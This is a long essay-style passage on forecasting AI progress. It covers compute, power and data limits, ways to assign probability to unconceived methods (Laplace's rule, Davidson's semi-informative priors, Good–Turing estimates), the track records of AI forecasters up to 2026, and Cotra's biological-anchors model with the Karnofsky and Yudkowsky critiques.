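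Electricity sets a similar limit. If training compute grows fourfold each year and chips become 1.5 times as efficient each year, runs of the same length will need about 2.7 times as much power each year. If a run draws one gigawatt today, an equally long run in a little over eight years would need 3,500 gigawatts, roughly the average output of all the world's power stations.

The supply of human-written text also grows far too slowly to keep up with training. This limit may be easier to get around, because models can learn from data they generate themselves in simulations or by acting in the world. Genewein and colleagues think developers may manage the switch to such data fairly smoothly.

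Hardware has more room to improve. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu thought a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency was possible with today's kind of transistor. If efficiency keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, engineers will reach that limit in about 2036. Going further would take a new technology with its own S-curve of improvement.

Progress would continue more slowly if spending levelled off. With the other two rates unchanged, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of about tenfold. Over a decade, it would grow about 3 million-fold instead of 10 billion-fold. If the Epoch index follows the logarithm of effective compute, which is only a guess, it would rise by about 9 points a year instead of 14. The slowdown could be greater, because Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured algorithmic progress up to 2023 depended on growing scale.

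Growth could also speed up before any of these limits takes effect. If AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, progress may accelerate, and Genewein and colleagues consider even faster-than-exponential growth possible. They expect frictions to eventually slow such growth into an S-curve, but do not know when. Forecasters can overestimate or underestimate the inputs. A prominent 2020 AI forecast, for example, misjudged the rate of growth.

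### Abilities that nobody measures yet

A trend covers only what people chose to measure, even if it continues exactly as predicted. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that forecasters who extend present abilities tend to imagine the same systems, only better and cheaper. He reproduces a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could and could not do. The table omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, so someone who correctly extended every row would still have missed most of what made AI important by 2025.

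Erdil applies this criticism to a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who predicted that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation starts with the 20% of tasks, by wages, that language models could affect, and assumes that automating 23% of those would be worth the cost, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves about 30% of the labour cost of these tasks, and labour is about half of their total cost, so they become 15% cheaper. That makes them about 17.6% more productive. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives roughly 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

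The weak point is the 20%, which is based on what language models could do when researchers made the estimate. If later systems could affect 60% of tasks and nothing else changed, the result would be about 2.4%, though the other figures would probably change too. Erdil thinks Acemoglu's result is reasonable for better language models, but not for whatever AI becomes in ten years.

For tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, he prefers to start from the human brain, which proves that some method can do them. By his estimates, a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ in its first thirty years. Developers already train models with more computation than that, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one will take between 10³⁰ operations, perhaps the total developers have already used, and 10⁴⁵, his upper limit for evolution. If every power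 of ten in that range is equally likely, a thousandfold increase in computation by 2030 would cover three of the fifteen, giving a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model.

The even spread over powers of ten is convenient but not based on data, so the resulting 10% is much less reliable than a ten-year forecast of the cost of solar panels. Erdil's case against relying only on measured trends is stronger. He accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. But good benchmarks for robotics and remote office work did not exist when he wrote, and he expected that the systems of the time would have done badly on them. A straight line through such low scores could put success decades or centuries away, much as the trend on MATH seemed to require 10³⁵ parameters for a score of 40%, which Minerva passed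 a year later.

Missing measurements can also make a forecast too optimistic. Benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may improve at those much faster than at managing people or repairing a house. A steady rise in the Epoch index would then make AI's progress on the rest of human work look faster than it was.

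## Giving a probability to what nobody has thought of

Extending a trend allows for unknown methods indirectly, because earlier inventions contributed to the past rate of progress. A forecaster can also allow for them directly by giving some probability to "something not on my list", which philosophers call the *catch-all hypothesis*. It is hard to know how much probability to give it or what would count as evidence for it.

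### A hypothesis without predictions

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis gains probability if the evidence was more likely under it than under its rivals. Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses about the best score on some AI benchmark. Under A, the score rises a few points a year, and under B, it has levelled off. The forecaster gives each hypothesis 50%, and then the score jumps 40 points in one year. If the jump had a 1% chance under A and a 0.1% chance under B, Bayes' rule raises A to 91%. But the jump was very unlikely under A too, so both hypotheses may be wrong.

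Adding a catch-all makes that conclusion possible. In this example, the catch-all starts at 5%, and A and B split the rest evenly. If the jump had a 20% chance when neither A nor B is true, the catch-all rises to 66% and A falls to 31%. If that chance was only 1%, the catch-all ends at 9% and A at 83%. Nobody can work out what the chance should be, because "neither A nor B" covers every theory that nobody has thought of, and each would lead to its own prediction.

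The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested comparing only the theories on the list. After the jump, A is ten times as probable as B, whatever the probability of the catch-all. This ratio is enough to choose between two theories, but a dated forecast of AI needs probabilities that cover everything that could happen.

Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suspects that AI is a field where the true hypothesis is often not among those forecasters consider. He notes that observers generally failed to predict the rise of large language models, including researchers who had spent years thinking about advanced AI. But he warns against giving up on probabilities, because people who write scenarios instead may assume even more firmly that they know broadly how events will unfold.

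### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that the lists of theories scientists consider are usually incomplete. Scientists often support a fundamental theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. In the past, they repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence at the time supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. Stanford inferred that today's scientists are probably in the same position.

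One of his examples is heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and build the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material.

A common reply is that there are now far more scientists, with better instruments and methods, so they have searched the alternatives more thoroughly than Darwin's generation could. Stanford answered that modern funding and peer review favour safe projects, which may make scientists less likely to explore radical ideas.

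The reply has less force for AI forecasts than for theories of nature. A larger research community probably has a more complete list of methods today, but it also adds to the list faster, and a forecast for 2040 depends on those additions. Someone might rule out language models, world models and every other known approach, and conclude that AI will stall. This is the kind of reasoning by elimination that Stanford criticised. His argument shows that the list probably has gaps, but not whether a missing method would succeed.

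### When a new possibility turns up

Bayes' rule also doesn't cover how to revise probabilities when someone thinks of a new hypothesis. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, which they called "reverse Bayesianism". When a new possibility is discovered, the probabilities of the old ones all fall by the same proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same.

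Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI will first come from language models (60%) or from world models (40%), then hears of a third approach and gives it 20%. Under the rule, language models fall to 48% and world models to 32%, which keeps their ratio at three to two. The old possibilities lose probability to the new one, whereas in ordinary Bayesian revision, evidence eliminates some possibilities and the remaining ones gain their probability.

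The rule fixes only how the old possibilities share the lost probability, so the forecaster has to choose the 20% some other way. The rule also assumes that learning of the new possibility gives no information about the old ones, but in AI it often does. When researchers found that large language models did much better if they wrote out their working, they had discovered a new method, and the discovery also made language models look better relative to their rivals. A forecaster who kept the old ratio would have missed that second effect.

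Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to people who know that their list of possibilities is incomplete and assign a probability to whatever is missing from it. A discovery may then lower that probability if the list now seems nearly complete, or raise it if further surprises seem more likely. Which response is reasonable depends on the field.

### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. His answer also applies to an event that has never happened. Assume that the event has the same chance *p* of happening every year, and that before any observations every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* years without the event, the chance that it happens next year is

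1 / (*n* + 2)

After 60 years this is 1/62, or 1.6%. The chance that the event stays away for ten more years is

61/62 × 62/63 × … × 70/71 = 61/71

so the chance that it happens within ten years is 10/71, or 14%. By the same reasoning, it has an even chance of happening within the next 61 years.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains what goes wrong when *n* is small. Many people date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Under Laplace's rule, the participants should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on the unit of time, and counting each month as a trial raises the chance for the first year to 92%. After 60 years the unit hardly matters, since the chance for the next decade is 14.1% counting in years and 14.3% counting in months.

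For AI, the assumption that fails most clearly is that every year has the same chance of success. There are many more researchers in 2026 than there were in 1960, and they have vastly more computing power, so sixty early years without success are a poor guide to the next ten.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to repair the rule. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, for no more money. Instead of starting at 50%, he chose a first-trial probability *f*, the chance of success in the first year of serious research. In the simplest version, the chance of success after *n* failed years is

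1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *f* is 1/2. To choose a better value, Davidson looked at groups of comparable projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100. With *f* = 1/300, the 64 failures he counted from 1956 lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The chance of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is then 1 − 363/379, or about 4%, compared with about 20% under Laplace's rule.

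Davidson also used two definitions of a trial other than a year. One was a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and the other was a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest AI system. He expected both quantities to grow quickly, so there would be many trials before 2036. The table gives the resulting chances of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low *f* | Central *f* | High *f* |
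|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined such estimates, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and got a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave from 1% to 18% by 2036. The result depends most on *f*, which is largely a matter of judgement. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* rejected *f* altogether, arguing that a "first trial" at AGI is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability.

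The framework considers only the amount of research and the fact that AGI has not arrived. Davidson compares this to someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only those facts each year. That person would record 2026 as another failure, even though a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis that November. Davidson meant his figures as a starting point for people to revise with other evidence. In 2022 Epoch AI considered the near-term figures too high because AI systems were then far from AGI. The figures are probably too low now because they ignore how close the systems are.

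One of his conclusions does not depend much on the details. Decades of failure are weak evidence that AGI is far away. Anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 would have had to believe, before AI research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Estimating how often something new appears

Laplace's rule and Davidson's framework apply to events that somebody has already described. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method for events nobody has described, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The method estimates the chance that the next observation is of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

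Suppose a historian records 40 advances in AI, sorts them into kinds, and finds that 10 of them are each the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next advance will be of a new kind is then 10/40, or 25%, because that is the share of the recorded advances that would have been of a new kind to someone who knew only the other 39. If the chance stays near 25%, there is about a 94% probability that at least one of the next ten advances will be of a new kind.

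This is a rare case where data alone give a probability for something nobody has thought of. But the estimate assumes that all 40 advances, and the next one, are random draws from the same fixed population. AI researchers follow fashions, so one success leads to many similar ones, and new computers make possible kinds of advance that were not in the population before. The estimate also depends on how a historian chooses to classify the advances. Almost none may be one of a kind when classified by architecture, but 30 may be when classified by training recipe. Even an accurate 25% would cover small novelties as well as large ones, so it doesn't give the chance that a new method will run a factory.

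### The chance that the argument is wrong

Forecasters often have an argument for a very low probability, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for calculations of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Let *X* be the event and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

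P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe, which is a thousand times the report's figure and makes up nearly all of the total risk.

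Giving a scientific argument only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed is generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

Suppose someone argues from known methods that there is only a 1% chance of an AI system that can run a factory by 2040. A reader who is 80% sure that the argument is sound, and would otherwise give the system a 30% chance, should estimate 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 7%. The same correction lowers confident optimistic estimates and hardly changes those near the middle. If an argument makes the system 99% likely, and the same reader would otherwise give it 50%, the result is 89%.

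Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and a calculation. Any of the three can be wrong. In the lithography forecasts of the 1970s, the optical theory and the arithmetic were right, but the model contained the wrong numbers for lenses and focus.

The formula holds for any event, but for AI it is hard to estimate P(*X* | not *A*), the chance that the system comes about if the argument fails, which is the catch-all again. More arguments help only if they are independent, and ten arguments for a ceiling may all assume that nobody will invent a better method.

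### Brooks on imagined magic

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, thought that people who appeal to unknown technology make their claims impossible to test. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would see it play films, record sound and do arithmetic very quickly. He would have no idea how it worked, so he could not tell what it was unable to do. He might suppose that it could run forever without recharging or turn lead into gold.

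Brooks argued that AGI is in the same position. Nobody knows how to build it, so people can credit it with any power they like, and "anything one says about it is no longer falsifiable". When critics told him that he didn't understand how powerful AGI would be, he replied that this was not an argument.

He was right about that, because "somebody may invent a way" is as good a reason to expect teleportation by 2040 as to expect a robot that runs a factory. But Brooks also made claims about limits in the same essay. He wrote that systems able to label a photograph as people playing Frisbee had no chance of answering questions such as whether a person can eat a Frisbee. This was true of the systems of 2017, but language models now answer such questions easily. He also saw the success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, as an isolated event, though he thought there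 could be others.

The best reply to Brooks is to give a probability and a date. A forecaster who gives 50 inventions a 30% chance each by 2030 makes a claim others can check. If about 15 of them arrive, the allowance for unknown methods was reasonable, and if only two do, it was far too generous. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The collective probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, although they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

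Scoring works less well for rare events. Sempere considers a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. The second will have the better record until a catastrophe comes, which takes 50 years on average. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, the penalties add up to 0.98 for the forecaster who said 2% and 1.00 for the one who said 0%, so their scores are nearly equal even then.

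The arrival of AGI is also a single event, so no outcome could refute a 30% chance of it by 2040. Forecasters can only be tested on nearer-term questions about AI, where they have to allow for the same unknown methods. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) proposes a similar test for sceptics, in which anyone who believes that language models have a fundamental limit names a specific task beyond it now and agrees to change their mind if a model succeeds.

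### Unknown obstacles

Carlini, a computer security researcher who was about to join Anthropic, believed that something fundamental would stop language models from improving exponentially, though he admitted, "I have no earthly idea what that limitation will be". He reasoned that people who scale up a technology across many orders of magnitude usually meet problems they didn't foresee. But he had once thought, wrongly, that training on next-token prediction would never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He concluded that AI could surpass human experts within three to five years or could plateau.

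His example of an unforeseen obstacle is spaceflight. The American space agency NASA began in 1958, put a person in space three years later and landed people on the Moon in 1969. Anyone extending that progress would have expected a lunar base and a trip to Mars. But NASA's share of federal spending, which had grown about fortyfold in seven years, then fell by half and never recovered. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. The obstacle was that voters and politicians no longer wanted to pay.

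Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to expect AI either early or late. Suppose a forecaster's median estimate for some AI milestone is 20 years from now, with an 8% chance that it comes within 10 years and an 8% chance that it takes more than 40. If the forecaster becomes less sure but keeps the same median, both chances might rise to 24%, while the chance of arrival within 30 years would fall from 79% to 66%. These figures come from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of years, with its width doubled for the less certain forecast.

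A person who says "we know very little, so AGI could come within ten years" and one who says "we know very little, so it could take a century" can both be right. But ignorance alone doesn't justify moving the median estimate in either direction. That requires evidence about whether surprises more often bring AGI sooner or delay it, and past forecasts provide some.

### How forecasters of AI have done

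In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI benchmark scores over the next four years. Their median forecast for June 2022 on the MATH problems was about 13%, but the AI model Minerva scored 50%. Progress was also faster than they expected on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, but slower on a test of recognising images subtly altered to fool the system.

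Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 after an hour's discussion with his research group. They listed possible improvements to Minerva, such as a calculator or a better way to choose among its answers, and estimated how much each would add. They also looked at past rates of progress and allowed a 12% chance that nothing significant would happen. Steinhardt raised the resulting forecasts because he had underestimated progress before. His median was 73% on MATH and 82% on MMLU, while the Hypermind forecasters gave about 64% and 73%. The best scores were about 70% and 86%. His upward adjustment was a simple allowance for methods missing from the list, and it worked well over one year.

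In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made predictions about AI and other threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened in AI.

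| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same general improvement in language models lay behind all four mistakes, so they were not separate. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, which shows that they did not simply underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to be capturing at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

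Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a program that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but there was still no evidence that it beat the program.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the AI writer Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd expected faster progress than most but still underestimated it badly. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on a programming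 test by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

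He traces his errors to two causes, neither involving unimaginable inventions. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had guessed that it would fall back halfway to the older trend, but it didn't. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both errors, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

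This record is good evidence that forecasters have recently underestimated AI on measurable tasks, especially in mathematics. But it covers only a few years, and most of the questions are about benchmarks. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In the 1970s Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Early neural networks and programs that reasoned with hand-written rules had produced some impressive results, and most of the obstacles to further progress were unknown.

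Recent examples are easy to find as well. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and marked four of them as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by about 2021.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
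- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The only prediction that came true was a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The site selects the most prominent public predictions, so its 20% success rate does not apply to AI forecasts in general. Most of the misses are about work, where progress depends on more than what a model can do. Brooks warned in 2017 that AI and robotics take far longer to spread than researchers imagine. He had seen factories running on 1990s software because it still worked and replacing it was expensive.

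Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. He also reports that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. That made it one of the most accurate forecasts he examined, although it overestimated the speed of progress and most others underestimated it.

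Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. His group defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

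### The dates people gave in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the new dates for AGI that a panel of experts and superforecasters gave in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial AI system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

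The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' chance by 2050 falls to about 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

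The panel's nearer forecasts already look slow. METR, a research group, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Experts expected models to reach eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters expected this by 2028. Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed to be on track in October.

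Moving the 2050 date earlier by a similar factor would be a guess, because nobody knows what the factor should be. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it doesn't help much in deciding whose distant forecasts to trust. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues find that estimates have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They also note that rewording the same definition in a survey can shift the median estimate by 10 to 15 years. They recommend that governments prepare for several possible dates rather than one.

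The recent errors are a better reason to expect early success on tasks that a computer can check than to expect early AGI as the panel defines it, because a single desk job in which AI lags would delay the date for AGI.

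## A forecast built on known methods, and how it fared

Most predicted dates for advanced AI come with little explanation of how they were reached, so when one proves wrong it is hard to find the mistake. The calculation in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is easier to check. Ajeya Cotra wrote this draft report of more than 200 pages for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

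Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, assuming they gradually became cheaper, and in which year a developer might be able to afford that compute.

### The compute needed with 2020 methods

Cotra started from the human brain because it is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. Her central estimate was that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She allowed ten times as many for a neural network of similar ability, since the architectures of 2020 seemed less sophisticated. Judging by the usual ratio of operations to parameters, such a network would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. The compute to train it is then

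training compute = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the number of operations per "subjective second", the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. *H* is the *horizon*, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. *N* is the number of stretches of that length in the training run, and it grows with the number of parameters.

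The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word and at most a few minutes for a customer-service call, but judging an ability such as long-term planning might take years. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. With *F* at 10¹⁶ and *N* at about 3 × 10¹⁴, training takes about 10³² FLOP if the horizon is 30 seconds and about 10³⁸, a million times as much, if it is one year.

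She also used other estimates. The table lists all her "anchors", the biological quantities that might indicate how much compute is needed, with the weights reported in a 2022 summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | What training would have to match | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | the operations of one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, with a short, medium or long horizon | the training of a brain-sized network, as above | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ | 65% |
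| Genome | the training of a network as powerful as a brain, with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | the operations of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | more than any of the anchors suggests | not given | 10% |

Some of the medians include large adjustments. A brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years, but Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher. She raised it partly because the machines people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because a low figure would have made it quite likely that a model the size of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, was already transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the nervous system of a tiny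 worm.

The last row is a catch-all hypothesis, but it covers only the possibility that transformative AI needs far more compute than any anchor suggests. Cotra also allowed for unknown methods by treating each anchor as standing for a "relatively broad space of 'unknown unknown' paths" of similar difficulty, not just the method she described. Her forecast therefore includes an undiscovered method that needs 10³³ FLOP, but gives little weight to one that needs 10²⁵ FLOP.

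### When someone could pay for it

According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040. She expected spending to level off eventually at 1% of the largest national economy's output, a ceiling she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

She also expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. For the later decades she relied partly on technologies that might never work, such as optical computing, and partly on ones nobody had thought of. She considered these hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates. Finally, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

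Under these assumptions, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year between 2025 and 2040, the product of 1.4 from spending, 1.3 from hardware prices and 1.3 from algorithms. Combining this growth with the anchors, Cotra's model gave an 8% chance that someone could afford the training by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The model's median was 2052, and she adopted 2050 as her own median for transformative AI. In August 2022 she moved that median to 2040.

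### Breakthroughs and steady progress

In a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reprints in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra distinguished steady algorithmic progress from breakthroughs. Steady progress consists of many improvements to architectures and learning algorithms, each of which somewhat reduces the compute needed for training. A breakthrough takes the difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible". Her halving times apply only to steady progress.

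Under this definition, a breakthrough matters mainly in the 10% of cases where none of the anchors is high enough. If an anchor is right, training is already feasible in principle and only has to become cheaper. But a new idea could also make feasible training a thousand times cheaper all at once. Steady progress of 30% a year, roughly the rate Cotra assumed, would take 26 years to do the same.

She knew that the model left such ideas out. She expected its probabilities to be too low for distant dates such as 2075, because by then researchers would probably "have found an entirely different path to TAI". She also expected them to be too high for near dates such as 2025, because a developer who could afford the compute might still lack suitable data, or have to wait for safety testing or regulators.

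### Karnofsky's case for a bound

Open Philanthropy's chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the report. He thought it almost certain that nobody would build transformative AI in the way the model describes, by one enormous run of trial and error. He wrote that the method "doesn't 'pinpoint' likely dates for transformative AI", but he still found it useful for setting limits on the date. His argument has three premises:

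- **The method works.** Training a large enough network with something close to known methods would produce transformative AI at some cost.
- **The cost becomes affordable.** Developers will be able to pay it by some year.
- **Somebody acts.** By that year, somebody will have built transformative AI in this way or in a cheaper one.

The conclusion is that AI will reach at least a certain level of capability by a given date, so new methods can only make it more likely to be true. Cotra made the same point about the year in which her route becomes affordable: "it is plausible that somebody develops it through that route or any cheaper route".

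Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He expected that by 2060 the world would be "swimming in compute" and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would be mildly surprised if they failed, which he would normally translate into a 60% to 65% chance of success. He lowered it to 50% because he thought such an extraordinary claim carried a burden of proof.

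These are cautious figures for a bound, but the conclusion depends on all three premises. Someone who is 80% sure that the method works, 80% sure that it will then become affordable in time, and 80% sure that somebody will then act should be only about 51% sure of the conclusion.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a series of imaginary conversations, including one with Open Philanthropy. He argued that the makers of AGI would reach it by "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way". A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought comparing the number of operations was equally pointless, because brains and computers use them so differently.

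Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that compute is a much better measure than power. AI systems had improved systematically as developers used more compute, and they had begun to manage tasks such as vision as their compute came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. This is a good reason to treat compute as relevant, but it does not show how much compute AGI needs.

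Yudkowsky's point about different methods also does little to weaken Cotra's estimate as an upper bound on when AI will arrive. If the eventual method needs less compute than hers, AI arrives earlier, which is consistent with the bound. If it needs more, developers can use her method first, provided that it works. His objection does show that her figure may be a poor guess at the actual date, which Karnofsky had already accepted.

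Yudkowsky's more serious objection is to the premise that the method works. When the imaginary Open Philanthropy asks whether its calculation gives at least a soft upper bound, he replies, "You assume that the architecture you're describing can, in fact, work at all". He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". Karnofsky thought that something not too far from the GPT architecture had a good chance of working, and called a slightly modified version of the premise "tentative and probably true".

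Yudkowsky's main historical example supports his doubt. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would be that fast by about 2010, and that strong AI would arrive with them. The hardware reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Moravec had no method for turning so much computing power into intelligence, and his figure left out the computation needed for training. Cotra included training and started from methods whose results were already improving with scale. Her premise therefore had much better support than his, although nobody had tested it at anything near the scale she described.

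Karnofsky drew a different lesson from Moravec's 1988 forecast. He argued that if transformative AI arrives within a few decades of 2010, the forecast will look impressive compared with the usual assumption that nothing of the kind was close. Moravec's estimate may well turn out to be a good rough indication of the right century, but it failed as a bound because AI did not arrive by the date he gave.

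### How the premises have held up

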